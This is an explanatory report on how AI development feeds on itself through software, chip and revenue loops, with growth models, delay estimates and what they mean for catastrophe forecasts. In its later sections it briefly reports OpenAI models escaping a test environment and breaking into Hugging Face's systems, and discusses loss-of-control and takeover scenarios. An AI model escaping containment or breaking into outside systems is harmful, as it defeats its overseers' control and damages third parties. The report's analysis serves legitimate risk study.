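# How fast AI development feeds on itself, and what that means for forecasts of catastrophe

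## What are the feedback loops in AI development?

Feedback loops in AI development are processes in which better AI helps produce even better AI. Companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next generation of systems, and to earn revenue that helps fund it. AI may one day also design the chips and run the chip factories. The speed of these loops affects how fast AI improves, and therefore how much time people would have to notice a danger and respond.

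The idea that AI development could feed on itself dates to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. Salvaggio (2026) connects this argument to today's debate in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

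Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If a machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, and each later gain is four fifths the size of the one before (8 percent, then 6.4), no machine in the series ever gets past about 1.6 times the ability of the original. If each gain is instead a fifth larger than the last (10 percent, then 12, then 14.4), the newest machine after twelve rounds is about 27 times as capable as the original. In both cases every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and his argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

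In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) includes it among more than two dozen attempts at a definition in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Economists tend to doubt that anyone can assume the thesis. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs into a bottleneck, an input that limits the whole process however much the other inputs grow.

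Good's argument also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. Twelve rounds would take three years at three months each, but thirty-six years at three years each.

### What goes into a better model

A training run is a long computation that produces a modern AI model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. AI companies divide their compute (computing hardware and its use) between training runs, experiments (trial runs that do not end up in a product) and inference (running finished models for customers or for the company's own research). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used only about 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 percent for experiments.

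Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by finding better algorithms, data and training methods. The usual measure of the second kind of progress is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given capability requires compared with a base year. Cunningham and colleagues use GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as their reference point. Matching its accuracy at predicting text took about 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019, so efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. They acknowledge that this measure is simple, and that a fuller one would include capabilities beyond predicting text and allow for efficiency gains that differ between small and large models.

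### The loops

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, which yields better AI on the same hardware. Anthropic tests one part of this loop by giving each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run faster. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it should not be read as a speed-up of real training. The loop is complete only when faster training code leads to a better model, and that model finds further improvements.

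In the hardware loops, AI helps make better chips or more of them, and those chips are used to train better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, separates making chips better from making more of them. Its main example of making chips better is AI that does all the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. The improved chips are then used to train AI that does better design work. Its example of making more chips is robots that mine the raw materials and build and operate the chip factories. The extra chips are used to train AI that designs better robots. Both examples describe complete automation, which is still hypothetical.

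In the money loop, better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy the compute and data for still better AI. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the growth of leading AI companies' compute at about 3 to 4 times a year and of their revenue at about 4 to 5 times. Cunningham and colleagues regard this kind of loop as "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of a single firm. It is harder to say how much of the growth the loop accounts for, since investors betting on future revenue also pay for chips.

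The loops overlap. Chips bought with revenue also let software researchers run more experiments, and a more efficient algorithm gets more out of every chip. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have the data on it in-house. It expects AI to automate chip factories last.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

When people say AI is "taking off", they may be talking about the current pace of progress, the strength of a feedback loop, its delay, or how far it can go. These can differ a great deal.

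Models approach the maximum score on single benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) too quickly for those benchmarks to show a long trend. On SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, they went from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. Researchers therefore use broader measures. The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. According to Anthropic, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The newer model thus succeeds about half the time on METR's test tasks of that length, which does not mean it can replace a person for twelve hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single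 score per model, so that models released years apart can be compared. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI for their own calibration but say that both measures have flaws.

The strength of a feedback loop is how much a given gain in AI adds to the next gain. A steep line on either measure does not prove that the loop is strong, because a company that doubled its staff and its chips every year could make rapid progress with no help from AI.

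The usual evidence for a feedback loop in AI research is uplift, the factor by which AI raises the research output of a person or a laboratory. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Even if each person did produce 4 times as much, the laboratory might not move 4 times as fast, because work that AI has not sped up still takes as long as before. Anthropic reports, for example, that human code review has already become a bottleneck. A constant fourfold uplift would also give only a one-time increase in the speed of research. For research to keep accelerating, each new generation of models has to bring more uplift than the last, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research.

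The delay in a feedback loop is the time it takes for one improvement to contribute to the next. According to Forethought, it ranges from months for training a new model to years for building a chip factory. A company can also lengthen the delay deliberately. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait postpones a model's contribution to AI research but doesn't make the model less capable of it.

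How far a feedback loop can go also depends on how much room for improvement is left. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel runs at 50 percent efficiency, no researcher, human or AI, can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have a long way to go. Forethought guesses that software as a whole could become more efficient by about 12 factors of ten, that chip technology could improve by about 6 factors of ten, and that chip production could grow by about 5 factors of ten using energy captured on Earth. It calls these numbers very rough, and no one has measured the software figure in particular. In one of its scenarios, a software loop advances rapidly for about 3 factors of ten and then slows down, which would be dramatic but far from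 an endless explosion.

### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

In much of the public argument, "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) refers to quite different things. Two researchers at METR report that people such as Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use it loosely, for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. By that definition, RSI has already begun. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* used the term for early signs, at Anthropic, that AI was contributing to faster AI research. A month later, an Anthropic essay reserved it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet." OpenAI reported "early signs" of RSI in current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The disagreement may be mostly about what the term means rather than about the facts.

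Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now distinguishes two kinds of recursive self-improvement (RSI). "Prosaic" RSI is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories, and "maximalist" RSI is an AI system that can design its own successor alone. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert instead counts a process as RSI only if the loop is closed, each generation brings larger improvements than the last, and friction does not reduce the loop's efficiency. Lambert expects plenty of friction, so he prefers the term "lossy self-improvement" for the current process.

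Terminology in the technical literature is also inconsistent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) criticise labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" for lumping together fundamentally different ambitions. In another survey with the same main title, Wen (2026) argues that a gain must leave the system better at producing further gains, so repeated optimisation alone does not qualify. Wen finds limited cases of this, but no reliable acceleration. Without such a distinction, the term covers old technology. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that self-improving computer systems have existed for decades (*Could AI ever build itself?*).

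Full autonomy and acceleration can also occur without each other. A laboratory with no humans could slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than its AI improved, as in the series that never gets past 1.6. A laboratory with a fixed human staff could keep speeding up if each new model made those people enough more productive. Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain in a note for METR that they stopped using RSI as a technical term because they feared adding to the confusion. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, the term this report uses from here on. It means progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or, in the software loop, hardware. A "software intelligence explosion" is self-sustaining acceleration produced by the software loop alone.

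### Catastrophe forecasts and their dates

A catastrophe forecast is a probability that AI causes a disaster of a stated size by a stated date. People often quote the probability without the date, which makes it nearly useless. If the risk is the same every year from the end of 2026, a 10 percent chance of disaster by the end of 2030 works out to about 2.6 percent a year. The same chance by the end of 2100 works out to about 0.14 percent a year. The later date also leaves decades to build new safety methods and institutions, while the earlier one leaves little time for anything but those that already exist.

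Clark's odds depend heavily on the date. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he gives about a 30 percent chance by 2027, and about 60 percent by the end of 2028, of an AI system that can train a more powerful successor with no human involved. His forecast concerns autonomy, though. Getting from there to a self-sustaining acceleration would take further steps, and getting to a disaster would take more again.

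Good also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, a prediction that the website Boys Who Cried AI lists as a failure. The miss counts against his timing, but it does not settle whether such a machine would start the loop he described.

The speed of these feedback loops may affect the kind of catastrophe as well as its timing. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One expects the software loop to produce an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, and worries most about a sudden loss of control over AI or a sudden concentration of power. The other puts more weight on chips and robots, expects the acceleration to build over 5 to 20 years, and worries more about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose their influence over events.

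## When does a loop speed itself up, and how does delay limit it?

A feedback loop speeds itself up when each improvement helps further research by more than it makes the next discovery harder. Most recent models of this start from a law of motion for technology, an equation for how fast technology improves at any moment, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

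dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

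With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, percentage growth slows. If β is 1, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount every year, so growth of 100 percent in the first year becomes 50 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third. Technology has nonetheless kept growing steadily, which Jones attributes to growth in the number of researchers.

### From the law of motion to three regimes

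Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If an improvement halves the compute that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Every doubling of efficiency therefore doubles the research workforce, with no new chips and no new people. (Algorithmic efficiency is strictly about training, so this step assumes that doubling it is worth as much to research as doubling the number of AI researchers.)

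Suppose also that nobody duplicates anyone else's work, so λ is 1. Jones's law then implies that efficiency doubles 1/β times whenever cumulative research effort doubles. This number is the returns to research effort, r. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

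The table applies this to three values of r, with a first doubling of 12 months in each case.

| r | Effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 | about 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6 | about 4.4 years |

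When r is below 1, progress continues but slows, because the research gets harder faster than the workforce grows. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and progress accelerates without outside help.

Human population growth followed the third pattern for a long time. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the population at about 200 million in the year 0. The first doubling took 1,100 years, and the next four took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also found better ways to farm it. Growth has since slowed, which fits the paper's claim that accelerating growth is only ever one part of an S-shaped curve.

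The example with no duplicated effort is on the fast side. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for duplication and for experiments, which need compute as well as labour. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where doubling the amount of labour multiplies the pace of research by 2^p. Their central guess for p is 0.3. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 11.2 and 10.4 months. Research needs ten doublings of efficiency to reach twice its original pace, compared with three when p is 1. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, and a smaller p makes the acceleration more gradual. Their range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

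### A one-time jump and a lasting acceleration

Automating research could also cause a one-time jump in the speed of progress, whatever happens afterwards. Davidson and Houlden consider an AI company that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much labour. In a simple version of their model, the larger number of researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and their faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5. The total speed-up is about 15 rather than 900 because the researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same compute for experiments. After considering other evidence, Davidson and Houlden settle on a median estimate of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, and they stress how uncertain this is.

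Suppose efficiency doubled every 12 months before automation, and automation then makes progress 8 times as fast. The first doubling afterwards takes 1.5 months. If r is 1.5 and there is no duplication, the next two take about 1.2 and 0.9 months. If r is 0.8, they take about 1.8 and 2.1 months, and progress keeps slowing. After twelve doublings, efficiency is again doubling every 12 months.

But those twelve doublings amount to a 4,000-fold gain in a little over four and a half years. The accelerating loop in the table, which starts without a jump, takes almost exactly as long to get that far. A loop can therefore produce a large gain before it fizzles out. Even a constant speed-up can matter a great deal. Ord points out that if AI made research 10 times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old rate.

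### Adding the delay

The discussion so far has assumed that an improvement can be used in research as soon as someone finds it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), a single-author preprint, accounts for the time an improvement takes to make research better.

Burtsev follows what happens to a small gain. Imagine that a laboratory makes a lucky discovery and ends up 1 percent ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Its lead tends to shrink, because the laboratory has reached the harder problems sooner. After a delay, though, its better AI also does better research, which adds to the lead. Burtsev writes the balance between the two effects as:

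dξ/dt = −vσ × ξ(t) + vχa × ξ(t − τ)

Here ξ is the lead, and v is the speed at which capability is already advancing. The first term describes how the lead shrinks, with σ measuring how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. The second term describes the feedback, which depends on the size of the lead at a time τ earlier, where τ is the delay. In that term, a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of this that gets through review, testing and training to reach the next system.

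The reproduction number R is the ratio of feedback to shrinking, χa/σ. The lead grows if R is above 1 and dies away if R is below 1, much as a disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case.

The delay limits how fast the lead can grow, but it doesn't affect whether R is above 1. However quickly the researchers work, a gain has to go all the way round the loop before it can add to itself, and it comes back at most R times as large. The growth rate of a small gain therefore cannot exceed ln R ÷ τ, where ln is the natural logarithm.

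With R = 1.5 and a delay of 3 months, a 1 percent lead can grow to at most 1.5 percent after 3 months and 2.25 percent after 6, so it doubles no faster than about every 5 months. With the same R and a delay of 3 years, which is closer to the time it takes to build a chip factory, the lead doubles no faster than about every 5 years. These limits apply only to the lead, and efficiency itself can double sooner, for instance because the company hires more people.

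The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect of deliberate waiting. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new model for research. If that wait were added to a 3-month delay, the fastest possible doubling time would rise from about 5 months to about 6. Adding 90 days instead, the top of Amodei's recommended range, would raise it to about 10 months.

In the software loop, much of the delay comes from training each new model. The research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, concludes that this delay would not prevent an acceleration, because a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making its models smarter. On the note's central assumptions, software has to double five times before software research goes twice as fast. Halving the training time takes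 one more doubling, so the whole cycle needs six doublings to go twice as fast, and the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

That result assumes that training runs have already been getting shorter as AI gradually took over the research. If automation came suddenly, while a training run still took 100 days, retraining would add much more delay. In a toy model of that case, the acceleration lasts about 16 months with retraining and about 5 without.

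### Why fast progress is weak evidence

The speed v appears in both terms of Burtsev's equation. If a company doubles v by hiring people and buying chips, the lead shrinks and feeds back faster by the same factor, so R doesn't change. Progress can therefore be fast even in a loop that damps every gain.

Feedback can also speed up progress a good deal without amplifying itself. Burtsev runs several scenarios in which capability crosses two thresholds, labelled AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level across many tasks) and ASI (artificial superintelligence, far beyond that). Without feedback, capability reaches them after 24 and 96 years. In a scenario where R never exceeds 1, it reaches them after about 21 and 74 years. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show different patterns, and nobody has measured it, so these dates are not forecasts.

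The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone notices. Suppose R has just risen to 1.1, the delay is 6 months, and a lead would shrink at a rate of 50 percent a year without feedback. Under Burtsev's equation, the lead then grows at about 4 percent a year and takes almost 18 years to double. Such slow growth would be very hard to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of research. It becomes obvious only if R rises further, research speeds up, or the delay gets shorter.

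R can also fall. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the maximum that current methods can achieve, so R eventually drops below 1. In one scenario, R stays slightly above 1 for a while, then falls back below it well before AGI. AGI still arrives after about 13 years instead of 24, because the laboratory keeps its earlier gains. A new method that raised the maximum capability could push R above 1 again.

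### One threshold in three notations

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration in terms of elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input changes by 1 percent. They say algorithmic efficiency accelerates if a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises the rate of improvement, dA/dt, by more than 1 percent.

Past discoveries affect later research by two routes. They directly make new discoveries harder or easier to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with research. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities of its steps. Adding the strengths of all routes gives the total elasticity, and progress accelerates if this is above 1.

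In Jones's law with AI doing the research, the direct route has an elasticity of 1 − β and the route through AI has an elasticity of λ. Their sum is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same as r = λ/β being greater than 1. Burtsev's R leads to the same place. If capability is the logarithm of efficiency, research gets harder at the rate σ = β and the feedback χa equals λ, so R is also λ/β. With λ = 1 and β = 2/3, for example, r and R are both 1.5 and the total elasticity is about 1.33. The numbers differ, but they all cross 1 at the same point. (Ord uses the letter r for the total elasticity, so his r and the one here are not interchangeable.)

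This agreement holds only if the exponents stay constant, compute is fixed, and AI supplies all the research labour in proportion to its efficiency. The last condition does not hold today, and it makes a large difference. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their formula into three factors that have to multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research effort;
- the percentage rise in research effort when AI capabilities rise by 1 percent;
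- the percentage rise in capabilities when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent.

If people still do much of the research, a 1 percent gain in efficiency might add only 0.5 percent to research effort. With returns (r) of 1.5, the product is then 0.75, which is below the threshold of 1, so progress does not accelerate. An estimate of r above 1 therefore describes what might happen after full automation, but cannot show that the loop already sustains itself. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the current loop below the threshold, though it is getting stronger.

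The elasticity version is also useful when several loops run at once. If better AI also raises revenue, which buys more chips and data, Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of those routes to that of the software loop. They adjust the software loop and the route through research compute for how much harder research gets. The route through training compute and data needs no such adjustment, because it can raise capabilities without any new algorithms. Contributions of 0.6 from software, 0.3 from money spent on training compute and data, and 0.2 from money spent on research compute would sum to 1.1. No single loop in that example could sustain an acceleration, but the three together could. (This assumes, among other things, that spending on chips and data grows in step with revenue.)

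Two companies can also form a self-amplifying loop that someone examining each one separately would miss. In Burtsev's model, suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from the other's discoveries. R for the pair is then 1.2, so a gain at either laboratory grows as it passes back and forth between them.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful across the economy. The narrow abilities alone could speed up gains in algorithmic efficiency while the broad ones lag behind, for example because they lack suitable training data.

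### What "infinity in finite time" means

In the r = 1.5 row of the table, each doubling takes about four fifths as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take only about 58 months in total. Under this equation, efficiency would therefore pass every finite number by about month 58. This is a "singularity in finite time", and Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth.

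The equation describes at most part of the path and breaks down before the end, so month 58 is not a prediction. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. One reason the equation breaks down is that software can improve only up to some limit, though nobody knows where it is. Davidson and Houlden model this limit by lowering r a little after every doubling until it reaches zero there. Progress stops accelerating before software reaches the limit, once r falls below 1.

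Delay also limits how much the loop can speed up. If the first doubling takes 12 months and r stays at 1.5, the thirtieth would take about 11 hours. Finding an improvement, training a model with it, testing the model and putting it to work would probably take longer than that, whether humans or AIs did the work.

Ord shows that when improvements arrive in separate rounds, capability can become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. Rounds of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on all fit within 2 years. But if the rounds last 1 year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, even though the rounds shrink towards zero. If rounds can never get shorter than some minimum, say a week, there is no singularity, no matter how much each round adds.

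Growth can still be faster than exponential in that case. Ord's example is a system that improves by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. If this pattern continued, capability would be finite at every date, even though it looks like the start of a singularity.

In the path that Ord finds quite plausible, each round gets shorter and progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research. Once the rounds are about as short as they can be, progress settles into exponential growth at a much higher rate than before. Finally, it slows down as it nears whatever limit applies. How much would change along the way depends largely on how short the rounds can get, which is likely to be very different for software than for chips and factories.

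## How long does one turn of each loop take?

One turn of the software loop can take from a day to most of a year, depending on how much of the model the developers change. A turn that needs a new chip factory takes about five years. These estimates don't include the time researchers spend finding the improvement.

### From a better idea to a better model

The quickest improvements change a model's instructions or the tools it can use, such as a web browser, without changing its internal numbers. Forethought thinks a company could build and test some of these changes within a day. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks, takes days to months. Forethought cites an estimate that selected changes like these improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 30 times more compute would. But it expects such changes to get harder to find,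 and the pace of improvement would then depend on how fast companies can train new models.

A full training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The newest runs may take even longer. Epoch AI found that among 38 leading language models released since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

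Epoch expects training runs to stop getting longer at about nine months. A long run commits a company to the algorithms and chips it had at the start, so past some point it would do better to wait and begin with better ones. If better algorithms and chips multiply the value of a day's training by e^g every year, the best length for a run is 1/g years. Epoch estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing for the money. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length about 8.6 months. On Epoch's trend, runs reach that length around May 2027, which would put them at seven or eight months by the end of 2026. But Epoch's 90 percent range for the date is August 2025 to September 2029, so a run of three or four months would still be compatible with the forecast.

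A developer can start using a new model for research very quickly. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before wider internal use. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February 2026, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the model's system card (the developer's account of its abilities and risks). Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on 7 April.

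### Chips, buildings and power

In the hardware loops, the delay depends on which part of the supply chain the improvement affects. Forethought notes that factories can often start making a new Nvidia design straight away, but producing a large stock of them takes many months. An improvement to ASML's machines takes longer, because ASML has to build the new machines and chipmakers have to install them before production can start. These estimates are rough, and Forethought expects the delays to shrink if AI speeds up the technology.

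The evidence on data centres is better because satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI tracks the largest ones using images, permits and company statements. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, puts the largest at under two years from empty land to operation. Even these figures involve some guesswork, because Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

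Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. OpenAI's larger Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs about two years. It runs on gas turbines next to the buildings at first, so the first computers don't have to wait for a connection to the electricity grid.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of a turn that included building a new data center. OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas and released it in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If that was the Abilene site, where construction began in 2024, the turn took roughly two years from the start of construction to the model's release.

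Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company has to wait about a year longer for every tenfold increase in its compute. It can rent a few hundred chips within days, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months. Beyond that, it has to wait for new data centres and perhaps new power plants, and at the largest scale for more chip factories. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for ASML's equipment. Building a new one takes four to five years, including permits.

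If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its recent rate of 2.2 times a year, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch thinks the longer waits would delay that to about 2035. The size of individual data centres showed no sign of such a slowdown by June 2026, when Epoch found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, Epoch's prediction is about a company's whole stock of chips, and the slowest steps are still to come.

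### From revenue to hardware

Revenue can grow much faster than anyone can build computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. If Anthropic had waited for that money before ordering hardware, most of the order would probably have arrived in 2027 or 2028.

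In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, and lenders put up much of the money before revenue jumped. They committed $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and about $15.2 billion for data centres whose construction had not yet begun. They pay for the chips in stages, as the chips arrive. Epoch expects the lenders to have paid about $24 billion, or 70 percent of the chip money, by the summer of 2027, some 20 months after the announcement.

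The steps of the money loop can happen out of order. Investors who expect a better model can pay for chips before the model has earned anything, so some of the hardware arrives sooner than past revenue would have allowed. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that companies often buy capacity before they know how much customers will want, so they have to guess. Anthropic had too little capacity in April 2026, and its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages.

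| Loop | Stage | Time | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | New instructions or tools | About a day at best | Estimate by Forethought |
| Software | Fine-tuning | Days to months | Estimate by Forethought |
| Software | Full training run | 3 months or more | Estimate by Chan and colleagues; Epoch AI measured the growth in length |
| Software | Review before wider internal use | 24 hours at Anthropic | Company procedure reported by IST |
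| Hardware | New chip design to a stock of chips | Many months | Estimate by Forethought |
| Hardware | Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Estimate by Epoch AI, based on past orders |
| Hardware | Large data centre | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Measured from images and permits, with projections for unfinished sites |
| Hardware | Large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Estimate by Epoch AI; the largest past US plants took 2 to 6 |
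| Hardware | Upgraded chip factory | About 2 years | Estimate by Epoch AI, based on delivery times |
| Hardware | New chip factory | 4 to 5 years | Estimate by Epoch AI, based on past projects |
| Money | Investment plan to most of the chips | About 20 months | One case, partly a forecast |

### Why the software loop probably closes first

The money loop is already running, but people still do much of the work in it. Of the other loops, Forethought expects that AI could do all the work first in software, then in chip design and last in chip production.

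Part of the argument is that AI companies already have the data on their own research, whereas much of the knowledge in chip research belongs to specialists at other companies, who pass it on from master to apprentice. Chip research tasks are also more varied, and an AI can't easily tell whether it has done one well, because many of the tests involve physical experiments. Automating chip production would also require advanced robots for mining, construction and factory work, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

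A company that wants faster progress will start with software, because that work gives results soonest. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, the software loop would complete at least 16 turns, at three months each, in the time it takes to build one chip factory.

This ordering is plausible, but the boundaries between the loops are not sharp. AI already helps design chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, so the chip loop has partly begun. Some software improvements are also slow, for example when an algorithm has to be developed together with new hardware or a model needs data from laboratory experiments. Forethought doesn't think these slow improvements would hold back the rest, because it regards them as minor sources of progress and expects AI to shorten their delays. That is a judgement about the future, and the slow improvements would matter more if the quick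 ones ran out early.

### What could shorten the delays

The most direct way to speed up the software loop is to keep improving one model instead of training a new one each time. A turn could then take days. Chan and colleagues list this among the possible ways to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how much it can achieve.

A company can also use efficiency gains to shorten its training runs, and faster progress gives it a reason to do so. Suppose AI tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms became 27 times as efficient each year instead of 3. In Epoch's formula, the best length for a training run would then fall from 8.6 months to about 3.3. A nine-month run would make little sense in a field that was moving that fast. (Whether training time could nonetheless stall the loop is a separate question, taken up later.)

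Construction can also speed up, as Colossus shows. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, or open a large site one building at a time. Anthropic is building its data centres at five sites with several developers, so no single developer has to find all the land and power. Robots might eventually build faster than people. Epoch still expects longer waits overall, because a company that saves a year on a data centre may then need a new chip factory.

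### What could lengthen them

Training runs could get longer before they get shorter, if Epoch's trend continues. Safety work can also add time. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to make its systems more secure. OpenAI held back a large run for future versions of Astra until 28 August.

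OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It later concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release, so they can slow the loop itself.

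The 14-day wait that Anthropic has planned would add about 15 percent to a three-month training run. Mythos Preview went through a one-day review, and there is some reason to want more time than that. According to IST, the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, while staff were using it under monitoring. Anthropic was concerned about what the model might do over long tasks with network access, which is hard to test in a day.

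Data centres face more ordinary delays. Introl's *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020* cites a projection by the research firm Sightline that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity due in 2026 would be delayed to 2027 or later. Introl, which sells data-centre services, blames shortages of transformers and other electrical equipment more than design or finance. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) adds local opposition and new legislation to the obstacles. Even so, Uptime counted 84 new proposals for sites above 100 megawatts in the first half of the year.

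### Model releases as a check

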